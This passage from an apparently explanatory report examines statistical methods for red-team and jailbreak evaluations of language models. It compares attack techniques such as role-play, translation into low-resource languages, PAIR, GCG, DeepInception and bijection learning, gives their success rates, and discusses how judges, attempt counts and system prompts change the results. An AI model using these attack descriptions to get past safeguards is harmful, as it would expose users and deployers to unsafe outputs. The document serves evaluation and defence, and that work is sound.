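The success rates are 30% and 20%. If the team treated them as two unrelated samples, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of 11.9 points and could easily be due to chance. Most of that uncertainty comes from variation among the goals, since some are easy on both models and others are hard on both. Comparing the models goal by goal removes this shared variation and reduces the margin of error to 7.1 points.

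McNemar's test uses only the 14 goals on which the models differ. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of these goals would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 12 to 2 would have a probability of about 1.3%. The standard version of the test is too conservative, so the mid-*p* version counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, which gives 0.7%.

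Miller recommends paired analysis when two models answer the same questions, because it improves precision without requiring more data. The same reasoning applies to two attack techniques tried on the same goals. If each goal is attempted repeatedly, a team should first calculate each technique's success rate per goal and then compare those rates. Miller also advises calculating beforehand whether a test is large enough to detect the difference that matters. At the rate of disagreement in the table, a team would need about 430 goals for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

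### Twenty-one comparisons

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven open-weight models. Every model received the same 250 prompts, 50 from each of five families: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, instruction override (a false command to cancel the safety rules) and obfuscation (including ciphers and translation). The main judge was a language model that counted full or partial compliance as success. A second judge counted as success any response of at least 50 characters without a stock refusal phrase.

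| Model | Direct | Hypothetical | Obfuscation | All 250 prompts | All 250, phrase judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 94% | 72% | 62.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 82% | 60% | 30.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 66% | 62% | 29.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 56% | 56% | 26.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 0% | 32% | 62% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 26% | 60% | 18.4% | 40.8% |
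| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 18% | 64% | 17.2% | 16.8% |

Niloy and Rahaman tested all 21 pairs of the seven models and found 14 significant differences at the 5% level. They did not correct for the number of tests, on the grounds that the study was exploratory. If all seven models had been equally vulnerable, 21 tests at this level would still have produced about one false positive on average. The chance of at least one would have been about 66% if the tests were independent, which they aren't quite, because each model appears in six of them.

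Holm's correction limits the chance of making even one false claim. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false claims among those a study makes. It compares the *i*-th smallest *p*-value with 0.05 × *i*/21 and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Repeating the unpaired tests from the published rates gives 14 significant pairs without correction, 13 after Benjamini–Hochberg and 9 after Holm. All six comparisons involving Mistral-7B remain significant after both corrections, so its weakness on these prompts, as scored by this judge, is well supported. The order of the models in the middle of the table is much less certain.

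The paper also uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two independent samples, even though every model received the same prompts. With yes-or-no labels, the test amounts to comparing two percentages. McNemar's test would have suited the paired design better, but it needs the label for each prompt, and the paper gives only totals. The models here tend to fail on the same prompts, so pairing would probably have increased the power to detect differences. Some real differences may therefore be missing from the 14, even though that number looks too high because of the lack of correction.

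Niloy and Rahaman also calculated confidence intervals from the *t*-distribution. These intervals are close to the Wilson intervals for overall rates between 17% and 62% on 250 prompts. For the four models that answered none of the 50 direct requests, the same method would give an interval of zero width, even though the data are consistent with a rate of up to about 6%.

The study reports that model size "does not significantly predict" robustness. This is correct, but it is easy to misread as evidence that size and robustness are unrelated. The rank correlation was −0.64, a fairly strong tendency for larger models to resist attacks better. With only seven models, the correlation needed to be about 0.79 or stronger, in either direction, to be significant.

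### When pooling reverses the result

These seven models at least faced identical prompts. Pooled records from several exercises rarely have that balance, because attackers choose which technique to use on which goal. Consider two techniques with 100 attempts each:

| | Easy goals | Hard goals | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 72/90 (80%) | 1/10 (10%) | 73/100 (73%) |
| Technique B | 9/10 (90%) | 18/90 (20%) | 27/100 (27%) |

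B has the higher success rate on both easy and hard goals, but A's overall rate is 46 percentage points higher, an example of Simpson's paradox. A looks better because attackers used it almost entirely on easy goals and used B for the hard ones. This could happen if, for example, beginners tried a well-known technique on mild requests while experts saved a newer one for the most heavily guarded requests.

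An analyst can correct for the difference in goal mix by applying the same weights to both techniques. If easy and hard goals count equally, A scores 45% and B scores 55%. B's 10-point lead has a margin of error of about 14 points, because each technique has only ten attempts at one of the two difficulty levels. The data therefore do not establish that B is better, but they do show that A's apparent lead came from the choice of goals.

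The correction requires a record of how hard each goal was, judged separately from the attack results. The baseline rate is one possible measure of difficulty. If the dataset contains only technique names and outcomes, analysts can't detect the reversal.

### Building a regression

A small table is enough to compare two techniques across two kinds of goal. Pooled data may contain dozens of techniques, models and goals in uneven combinations. A regression, usually a mixed-effects logistic regression, can adjust for all of them together.

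A logistic regression works with the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*). A 10% success rate has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The regression adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds, because this can take any value, whereas adding percentage points could push a prediction below 0% or above 100%. For an attempt with technique *t* on model *k* at goal *g*, it is

log-odds of success = *α* + *β*_t + *γ*_k + *δ*_tk + *u*_g

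The starting term, *α*, is the log-odds of success for a reference case, here a plain request to model X with a typical goal. Suppose it is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% success rate.

The technique term, *β*, is the change when the attacker uses a technique on the same model. Suppose role-play has a *β* of 1.1. Since *e*^1.1 is about 3, role-play triples the odds, from 0.11 to 0.33, and the success rate rises from 10% to 25%. The same coefficient means different things in percentage points depending on the starting rate:

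| Rate without role-play | Rate with role-play | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |

If a paper reports only that a technique has "three times the odds" of success, readers can't tell whether the success rates differ by 2 percentage points or 25. Tripling the odds roughly triples the success rate only when success is rare.

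The model term, *γ*, adjusts the odds for each model in the same way. If model Y has a *γ* of −0.7, its odds of complying with a plain request are half those of X, and its rate is about 5%. A regression with only these terms would apply the same tripling of the odds for role-play to Y, and would predict a rate of 14%.

The interaction term, *δ*, removes that assumption. A *δ* of −0.8 for role-play on Y leaves a combined effect of 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, so role-play multiplies the odds on Y by only 1.35 and raises the rate from 5% to 7%. Interactions can be far larger. In the seven-model study, the odds of success were six times as high for hypothetical framing as for obfuscation on Mistral-7B (94% against 72%), but only about one-eighth as high on Llama-3-8B (18% against 64%). Averaged over all models, obfuscation succeeded more often (62% against 53%), which hides the reversal on Mistral-7B. The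 attack families may have been tested on different underlying goals, which could explain part of the gap between them.

The goal term, *u*, allows some goals to be easier than others. The regression treats it as a random effect, drawn for each goal from a normal distribution centered on zero, and estimates that distribution's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1.5, role-play on X succeeds 25% of the time at a typical goal, 60% at a goal one standard deviation easier, and 7% at a goal one standard deviation harder. The term also accounts for repeated attempts. Attempts at the same goal share the same *u*, so the regression no longer counts them as independent.

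Role-play's overall success rate on X would be about 31%, compared with 17% for plain requests. The role-play figure is higher than the 25% for a typical goal because easy goals raise the average more than hard goals lower it. Analysts who want to report a success rate should average the predictions over the goals rather than convert the coefficients directly.

The goal term separates a technique's effect from the difficulty of the goals only if testers try several techniques on the same goals. Without that overlap, the model needs a recorded measure of difficulty, as in the Simpson example. Some techniques may also work better on some goals than on others, and with enough data an analyst can let each technique's effect vary by goal.

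AI safety researchers are beginning to use such regressions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used a random effect for each prompt, reported odds ratios and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to its main tests. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) fitted a mixed model to 22,500 simulated attacks in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*.

### Cells with three attempts

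Thirty techniques and twenty models make 600 combinations, and pooled data will include only a few attempts for many of them. If a technique succeeded in two of three attempts on a new model, the 67% estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. Using the technique's average on other models instead would discard the little information those three attempts provide.

Partial pooling moves each cell's rate toward the technique's average across models, and moves it further when the cell has less data. Suppose that average is 20%, and the variation between models gives it the weight of ten attempts. The estimate for a new model with 2 successes in 3 attempts is then (2 + 2)/(3 + 10), or 31%. A cell with 200 successes in 300 attempts would hardly move, from 67% to 65%. A hierarchical regression does this for every cell at once and estimates from the data how strongly to pull. It also gives finite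 estimates for cells with no successes, where an ordinary logistic regression can push the estimated log-odds toward minus infinity.

Partial pooling underestimates real exceptions until enough data accumulate. This is usually acceptable when ranking techniques, because the highest rates in a large table tend to come from cells with few attempts, where chance can inflate the rate. It is a bigger problem for a red team searching for the one technique that breaks a particular model, and such a team should retest a suspicious cell instead of relying on the pooled estimate.

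In *HiBayES*, AISI's framework for this kind of analysis, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend hierarchical Bayesian regressions, partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. These regressions combine the data with a stated prior assumption about plausible values. One example shows how uneven sampling shifts an overall average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, but the test had more than five times as many reasoning questions. The average over all responses is therefore about 78%, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two domain scores. Both figures are correct, but the first describes performance on this mix of questions and the second gives the domains equal importance.

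*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, compared these regressions with the cluster bootstrap. On a benchmark for AI agents, the estimated effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data with the hierarchical regressions than with the bootstrap.

### Item response models

Education researchers faced a version of this problem long ago, when they wanted to compare pupils who had sat different exams. Item response models give each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and predict the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them. For red-team data, the simplest version is

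log-odds of success = vulnerability of the model − difficulty of the goal

This is nearly the regression above without the technique terms. A fuller version adds a discrimination value for each goal, which measures how sharply success on that goal separates vulnerable models from robust ones. The approach can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different lists of goals, provided the lists overlap or a third model was tested on both.

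Estimates for individual goals can also reveal faults in a test. If robust models "fail" a goal more often than vulnerable ones, the goal may be harmless or the judge may be misreading the answers. NIST's mixed models produce similar estimates. Using 22 language models and a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Red teams that sort goals into easy and hard by intuition may have the same problem.

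Using a single scale assumes that a model's vulnerability is the same across risk areas. A model with strong guardrails on weapons and weak ones on fraud doesn't fit this assumption and would need a separate value for each area.

### Where the guidance disagrees

Official guidance is mostly voluntary and general. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft AI 800-2 sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks in three stages, the last of which is analysis and reporting. In AI 800-3, which is more specific, NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they mean and presents mixed models as an alternative to simple averages. NIST says these models often give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but need more assumptions.

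Researchers disagree most about small samples. Miller bases his standard errors on the central limit theorem and considers the bootstrap unnecessary except for complicated designs. Luettgau and colleagues object that his methods need at least 20 to 30 data points per group, which expensive agent tests may not provide. Bowyer and colleagues put the threshold higher, at a few hundred, and found that Miller's adjustment for groups of related questions also gives poor intervals on small datasets. All sides accept that his formulas work on large benchmarks, and his own examples have between 164 and 9,622 questions. A red team with 50 goals should follow his advice to pair results and group related goals, but not use his intervals.

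Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations with samples of 15 to 100 items. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate, as Bowyer and colleagues do, and McNemar's mid-*p* test for comparing a pair. For estimating the size of a paired difference, he found that an older formula by Bonett and Price was much faster than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues had proposed, and more reliable in the worst cases. The formula adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement before calculating the interval, which for models X and Y above is 2.4 to 17.2 points. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, because most versions contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level.

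Researchers disagree more about how to handle multiple comparisons. Arawjo recommends corrections designed for many related tests, such as Shaffer's or Romano and Wolf's, which lose less statistical power than simpler ones. Luettgau and colleagues claim that a single regression needs no correction because it estimates everything simultaneously. But a regression that treats every model as unrelated to the others would produce the same false alarms as separate tests, even though it estimates everything simultaneously. Partial pooling reduces false alarms by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but how much it helps depends on the data and the prior.

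Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models different if their intervals don't overlap and equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. The first criterion would miss the difference between X and Y, whose separate intervals overlap even though the paired comparison shows a clear difference. The second could call two models equivalent only because one was tested too little. For example, an interval from 0% to 60% contains one from 20% to 25%, but that isn't evidence that the two models are equally safe. Arawjo is right to insist on an interval for the difference itself.

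### What regression cannot repair

None of these methods detects a biased judge. Under the phrase judge in the seven-model study, attacks succeeded on 16.8% of prompts against Llama-3-8B and 40.8% against Llama-3.1-8B. A difference that large on 250 prompts is significant by any test, with or without correction. Niloy and Rahaman traced it to the judge's list of refusal phrases, which contained only straight apostrophes. The judge therefore counted refusals written with curly apostrophes as successes, including 49 from Llama-3.1-8B. It also counted many confused attempts at decoding as successes. With a language model as judge, the two rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. That judge has not been validated against human labels either, and it labeled only 2.6% of all responses as fully harmful.

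More data would have made the false difference look more certain. Adding the judge to the regression would show that the two judges disagree, but not which was right. Finding that out requires human labels and a correction like Rogan and Gladen's. Good agreement between judge and humans is not a substitute for this correction. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers usually call almost perfect. With yes-or-no labels, the risk of false positives fell as agreement rose but never disappeared.

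Statistical analysis also cannot fully correct for unrepresentative goals. A random effect for goals extends the result to a wider population by assuming that the tested goals resemble a random draw from it. An analyst can reweight goals that the team sampled too rarely, but not goals that it never sampled. For example, Qiu drew 40 coding tasks from a single repository. Only three of the twelve repositories were large enough for this, and weighting could not make the results represent the other nine. Similarly, a red team that wrote all its goals in English cannot reweight them to represent other languages.

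Likewise, a regression estimates effects only for the techniques in the data. An analyst could also treat techniques as a random sample and predict a range for the next one's effect, but attackers look for methods that differ from those already tried. If thirty known techniques all fail, the upper bound on the bypass rate calculated from their attempts applies only to those thirty, and a new technique may still succeed every time.

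## Experiments that change one part of the measurement

Regression can adjust for which goals and models each technique faced, but it treats the labels, the number of attempts and the set-up of each attack as fixed. Researchers test how much each of these choices matters by varying it while keeping most of the test the same. Some choices raise or lower every bypass rate together, while others change the ranking of techniques or models, which is a bigger problem for anyone using the results to pick a defence or a supplier.

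### Changing the judge

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attack techniques on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), with the same 50 goals throughout, and scored the results with a keyword rule, a trained classifier and a model judge. The classifier gave each response a risk score and counted scores above 0.5. The model judge, Qwen3 30B, followed the written instructions of an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT, which give a refusal zero and otherwise score how specific and convincing the answer is. Averaging over the three models gives these success rates per goal, each from 150 pairs of goal and model:

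| Technique | Keyword rule | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages (translation) | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (automated search) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (automated search) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (role-play) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (automated search) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (automated search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
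| Persuasive prompts (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack (harmful examples) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No technique | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The first technique translates the request into languages with little training text. It ranks first under the keyword rule and last under the model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, for example, it returned a garbled English version of the request. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword rule counts it as a success. Each goal was also tried four times, once in each language, and one response without a refusal phrase was enough for the goal to count as achieved.

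The trained classifier also mistook translations for successes. It counted 40 of those 50 Vicuna responses as successes, but only 19 of the 50 were not translations, so at least 21 of the 40 were wrong. The judges also differ in which techniques they rate as successful, not just in how strict they are. The classifier gave DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes, no successes, while the model judge gave it 37.3%. Across the eight techniques, the rank correlation between the keyword rule and the model judge is about −0.45, so techniques that rank higher under one tend to rank lower under the other.

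The model judge may still be wrong, because Nguyen and colleagues did not check it against independent human labels. The judge, Qwen3 30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts that ranked first under its own scoring, although it helped guide PAIR too, which ranked only sixth. The three procedures used different rules to choose among several responses to the same goal, so the experiment changed both the judge and the selection rule. Even so, Vicuna had the highest average rate under all three judges, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2.

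Recently released safety judges still give different results. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports one-attempt success rates from two of them, and the rates differ by about 30% on two of its target models.

### Checking judges against people

The largest recent comparison of judges with human labels is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which covers 100 goals, four open-weight models, four attack techniques and plain requests. A first judge screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in 1,437 cases, or 22%, although the text swaps the two percentages.

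The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. One widely used judge scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold for "harmful" didn't help much. Taking a vote among the judges didn't help much either, because on some goals nearly all of them made the same mistake.

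A judge's false alarms can change how attack techniques rank. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each technique's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal, and each one is another chance for a false alarm.

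The coin-flip figure applies only to responses that one judge had already flagged. Most responses to attacks are plain refusals, which judges usually recognise, so accuracy over a whole red-team dataset would be higher. Nobody labelled the responses that the first judge passed as safe, so the correction can only lower a success rate, not add successes that the judge missed.

A second study, the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), looks far more reassuring. It compared a panel of three automated evaluators with 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement. The panel flagged only 2.3% of the responses that people considered safe, but it missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber. The team also re-examined all the disagreements but none of the agreements, so the review could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

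The two results are compatible. Suppose 3% of all responses are harmful, and a judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2.3% of the rest. Out of 10,000 responses, it flags 240 harmful ones and about 223 harmless ones. Nearly half of its reported successes are false, even though it labels about 97% of responses correctly. A judge can therefore be highly accurate on a mixed sample and still be unreliable for identifying which attacks worked, especially against models that seldom fail.

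People find many of these responses hard to classify too. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 responses, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. After settling their differences, they still labelled 108 as "ambiguous or partial". On the 132 clear cases, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with their labels 103 times and those of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, 102 times.

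### Changing the attempts and the search

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many responses two techniques could collect from Vicuna, while keeping the model judge. In the main test, DeepInception got one response per goal. Rewriting, in which the target model repeatedly rephrases the request, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses. In the follow-up, both techniques could collect at most five responses per goal.

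| | DeepInception | Rewriting | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 32% (1 response) | 64% (5 searches, up to 25 responses) | Rewriting by 32 points |
| Follow-up | 66% (5 responses) | 16% (1 search, up to 5 responses) | DeepInception by 50 points |

DeepInception's gain comes from repetition, although it fell short of the 85% that five attempts would give if all goals were equally hard.

The fall in rewriting is harder to interpret because the technique had both fewer responses and one starting point instead of five. Each revision builds on the one before, so a single search that begins badly may never recover. Running five searches of one round each would have kept the five starting points while matching the number of responses. The total number of calls would still have differed, because rewriting also uses calls to rephrase requests and check for refusals.

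Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the reversal is statistically significant. With 50 goals, the margins of error on the two gaps would be about 19 and 17 points even without pairing, so the choice of goals is unlikely to explain either gap. But they ran each set-up only once, and a search that depends on its starting point could give a different result if run again.

### Changing the configuration of an attack

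Researchers often publish a technique's success rate only for the best combination of settings, such as the starting template and the number of rounds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes two further figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) describes how far the best variant is from a typical one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of goals that at least one tested variant achieves.

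The paper calculates both for two techniques on the same 100 goals against Mistral 7B. PAIR uses a second language model to revise the attack. The test combined three PAIR templates with one, two or three rounds. Bijection learning teaches the target a made-up code and then makes the request in that code.

| | PAIR | Bijection learning |
|---|---|---|
| Variants tested | 9 | 36 |
| Best variant | 69% | 81% |
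| Mean of all variants | 39.7% | 15.9% |
| VSM | (69 − 39.7)/69 = 0.425 | (81 − 15.9)/81 = 0.80 |
| Union Coverage | 88% | 100% |

In the same data, bijection learning is ahead by 12 points when techniques are compared by their best variant, but PAIR is ahead by 24 when they are compared by their average variant. The first comparison is relevant to an attacker who knows the best settings in advance, and the second to one who picks settings blindly.

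Both measures depend on which variants the researchers include. Adding ten variants that never work would raise the VSM without changing the technique, and adding any variant can raise Union Coverage but never lower it. The two coverage figures above are also based on different numbers of tries. The 100% combines all 36 variants. PAIR's 88% combines only the three templates at three rounds, so all nine of its variants together might cover more.

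Six of the 36 bijection variants use a code that leaves every letter unchanged, so they don't encode the request at all. Those six average 66% and include the best variant, which produced the headline figure of 81%. The other thirty average 6%, and none exceeds 28%. A baseline rate for plain requests would show whether the rest of the attack adds anything on this model, but the paper doesn't report one.

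The paper argues that the PAIR templates are complementary because each breaks goals that the others miss. With one round, they succeed on 19%, 17% and 24% of goals. If each template's successes fell on goals at random, the three together would cover 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%, and the observed figure is 48%. With three rounds, the same calculation gives 93%, and the observed figure is 88%. The templates therefore overlap about as much as chance would predict, or slightly more. Some of the extra coverage could come from trying three times, and running the best template three times would show how much. A defender has good reason to report the share of goals broken by at least one template, since real attackers can switch templates, but that figure doesn't establish that each template exploits a different weakness.

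### Changing the instructions to the red team

Red teams receive instructions on what to look for before they attack a model. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found thirteen ways in which the instructions and surrounding rules differed. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and from no definition of harm to a detailed one.

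They then simulated red teams that differed only in their instructions. They took five real sets of instructions, written for human exercises by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and had a language model adapt each one to three risk domains: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy. Each set had three versions per domain, which named the whole domain, a narrower area within it, or one specific harm, giving 45 versions in all. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version, refined them with PAIR and sent them to five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed, leaving 20,812 valid attacks, which a single model judge scored.

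Feffer and colleagues analysed the results with a mixed-effects logistic regression of the kind described earlier:

log-odds of success = *α* + granularity + length + examples + definitions + *u*_domain + *u*_template + *u*_target

The *u* terms are random intercepts for the risk domain, the original set of instructions and the target model. The regression has no interaction terms. The likelihood-ratio statistic in the table measures how much worse the regression fits when it leaves out a property, so larger values are stronger evidence.

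| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% | 26.4 |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | 150.9 |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | 11.3 |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | 4.1 |

All four properties are significant at the 5% level, though definitions only just meet it (*p* = 0.042). Long instructions have the highest raw rate, but short ones rank higher once the regression adjusts for the other properties.

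The averages for granularity also hide differences between risk areas. For physical harm and autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7%. Attacks succeeded more often for psychological harm than for autonomy under broad instructions (20.7% against 19.2%), but less often under intermediate instructions (16.0% against 18.9%). A red team's conclusion about which risk area most needs attention may therefore depend partly on how it worded the task.

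The experiment provides better evidence on granularity than on the other three properties. Feffer and colleagues assigned granularity themselves, but examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so testing their effect means comparing whole sets of instructions that differ in many ways. The published averages imply that two of the five sets had examples. Even if those two had the highest success rates, that result would occur by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two sets from five. Simulating more attacks would not lower that probability, because there would still be only five original sets.

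Length varied between the 45 versions, but the regression has no random effect for the version, and about 460 valid attacks share each one. If attacks from the same version had an intraclass correlation of just 0.01 after allowing for domain and template, the design effect would be about 5.6, and the 20,812 attacks would give about as much information as 3,700 independent ones. The effect of length might still be statistically significant, but the weaker results probably would not be. Feffer and colleagues repeated the study with an unnamed frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target, and found the same patterns. This makes it less likely that the patterns are due to one attacking model, but the repeat used the same five sets of instructions.

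They also conclude that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. In the regression, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by 1.24 for domains and 1.31 for targets. This would raise a 17% success rate to roughly 20% or 21%, respectively. But the five targets were three Mistral models and two GLM models. Success rates ranged from 17% to 62% across Niloy and Rahaman's more varied group of seven, so a wider choice of targets would probably make the model matter much more.

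### Running the same test again

The same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each request was sent 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one kind of label.

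Part of that instability comes from using three labels. It averaged 24.9% across models, but fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance and to 11.4% when he merged it with refusal. Part of it also comes from the judge. At temperature 0, where a model should always give the same response, Qwen 2.5 produced five character-for-character identical responses to each of 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1, the judge did so on 1 of 643, so a judge's noise, like its error rates, can differ between models.

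The overall rate can stay almost the same even when many individual labels change. On Llama 3.1, an average of 5.6% of the responses to each request had a different label from that request's most common one. If a test asks each of the 876 requests once, the margin of error from resampling is therefore at most about 1.6 points. With 50 requests, it could be as much as 6.6 points. However, these are plain requests, and copyright accounted for much of the instability. Attacks that bring a model close to refusing could produce more variation.

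In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied randomness in the attack, the target and the judge, using four techniques, five open-weight models and two versions of Llama Guard as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so the judge's randomness had caused it. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32% with ten evaluations, was for Crescendo, a multi-turn technique.

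Monteuuis and colleagues describe the usual single evaluation as inflated, but their stricter rule is also biased, because one error by the judge is enough to discard a real success. A majority vote would reduce the noise without discarding successes over a single error.

The order of the techniques stayed the same under most of these changes, with PAIR ahead of TAP, a related search method, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. However, the paper gives conflicting sample sizes. An appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts with five runs of each, while the main text attributes a 50-point spread between runs to a set of only ten prompts. If there were only ten prompts, the stable order is weaker evidence than the appendix suggests.

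Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all randomness either. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two Claude models 20 harmless questions, ten times each, through a commercial service. Pairs of responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

### Changing the target's system prompt

Companies that deploy a model usually give it a system prompt describing its role. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested whether an ordinary role affects a model's resistance to attack. Park, Kim and colleagues prepared attacks against models without a persona, then sent the same text to each model under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait such as openness or conscientiousness. They used seven models, three techniques and 50 goals, set the temperature to 0 and had GPT-4 judge the responses.

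One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of goals by default and on 58% when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious persona. Another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% by default to 2% under one of the personas. Requests made without an attack failed every time, so the personas did not simply stop the models from refusing.

The change was large enough to reverse comparisons between models. These are the success rates for one technique, an automated search that uses the target's word probabilities:

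| Model | No persona | Conscientious | Extraverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 58% | 16% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 86% | 38% |

The smaller Llama 2 model looks safer than the larger one without a persona, but four times as vulnerable with the conscientious persona. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have nearly equal attack success rates by default, but differ by 42 percentage points with the extraverted persona. For three other models, all easy to break, the rates stayed between 90% and 100% regardless of persona.

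No trait was reliably safe or dangerous. The conscientious persona that added 56 points on Llama 2 7B for this technique added 4 points for PAIR and none for AutoDAN. The wording of the persona also mattered. On Llama 2 13B, the original description of an agreeable character lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases averaged 18.4%. Everyday roles that users had shared online, such as translator or maths teacher, changed the default rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 points.

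Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of 21 combinations of model and technique, at least one persona produced a higher success rate than the default. This count is less informative than it looks, because if the default were no different from the five personas, it would have the highest rate of the six only about one time in six. At least one persona would then beat it in about 17 or 18 combinations. The size of the individual changes is much better evidence that personas matter. A company would learn more from testing a model with the system prompt it intends to use than from a published rate for the default.

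### Which choices reverse a ranking

A change to the test preserves the order of techniques when it affects them all in the same way. If a judge has the same error rates on every technique, the measured bypass rates will be wrong, but the technique with the higher true rate will still score higher on average as long as the judge is better than guessing. The order can reverse when a change affects some techniques more than others. For example, the keyword rule mistook translations for answers, and only one technique produced many translations.

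By that test, four choices have reversed a ranking. Changing the judge reordered techniques, though not the three models in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Changing the number of attempts together with the structure of the search reversed the order of two techniques, as did reporting the average variant instead of the best. Changing the system prompt reversed the order of pairs of models. Giving techniques the same number of attempts doesn't always settle a comparison, because repetition can help some techniques more than others. Suppose one technique always works on 30% of goals and never on the rest, while another has a 20% chance of working on each attempt at any goal. The first has the higher success rate with one attempt per goal (30% to 20%), but the second does with five (67% to 30%).

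Random seeds, the target's temperature and repeated verdicts from one judge have so far mostly shifted overall success rates rather than the ranking of techniques. They can still reverse a close comparison on a small set of goals, but repeated runs will reveal this problem and averaging will reduce it. The effect of the red team's instructions is less certain. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, changing the instructions moved overall success rates by a few points and changed the order of two risk areas, but the experiment used only one attack method, so it cannot show whether different instructions would favour different techniques.

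## Benchmarks that run the same techniques against many models

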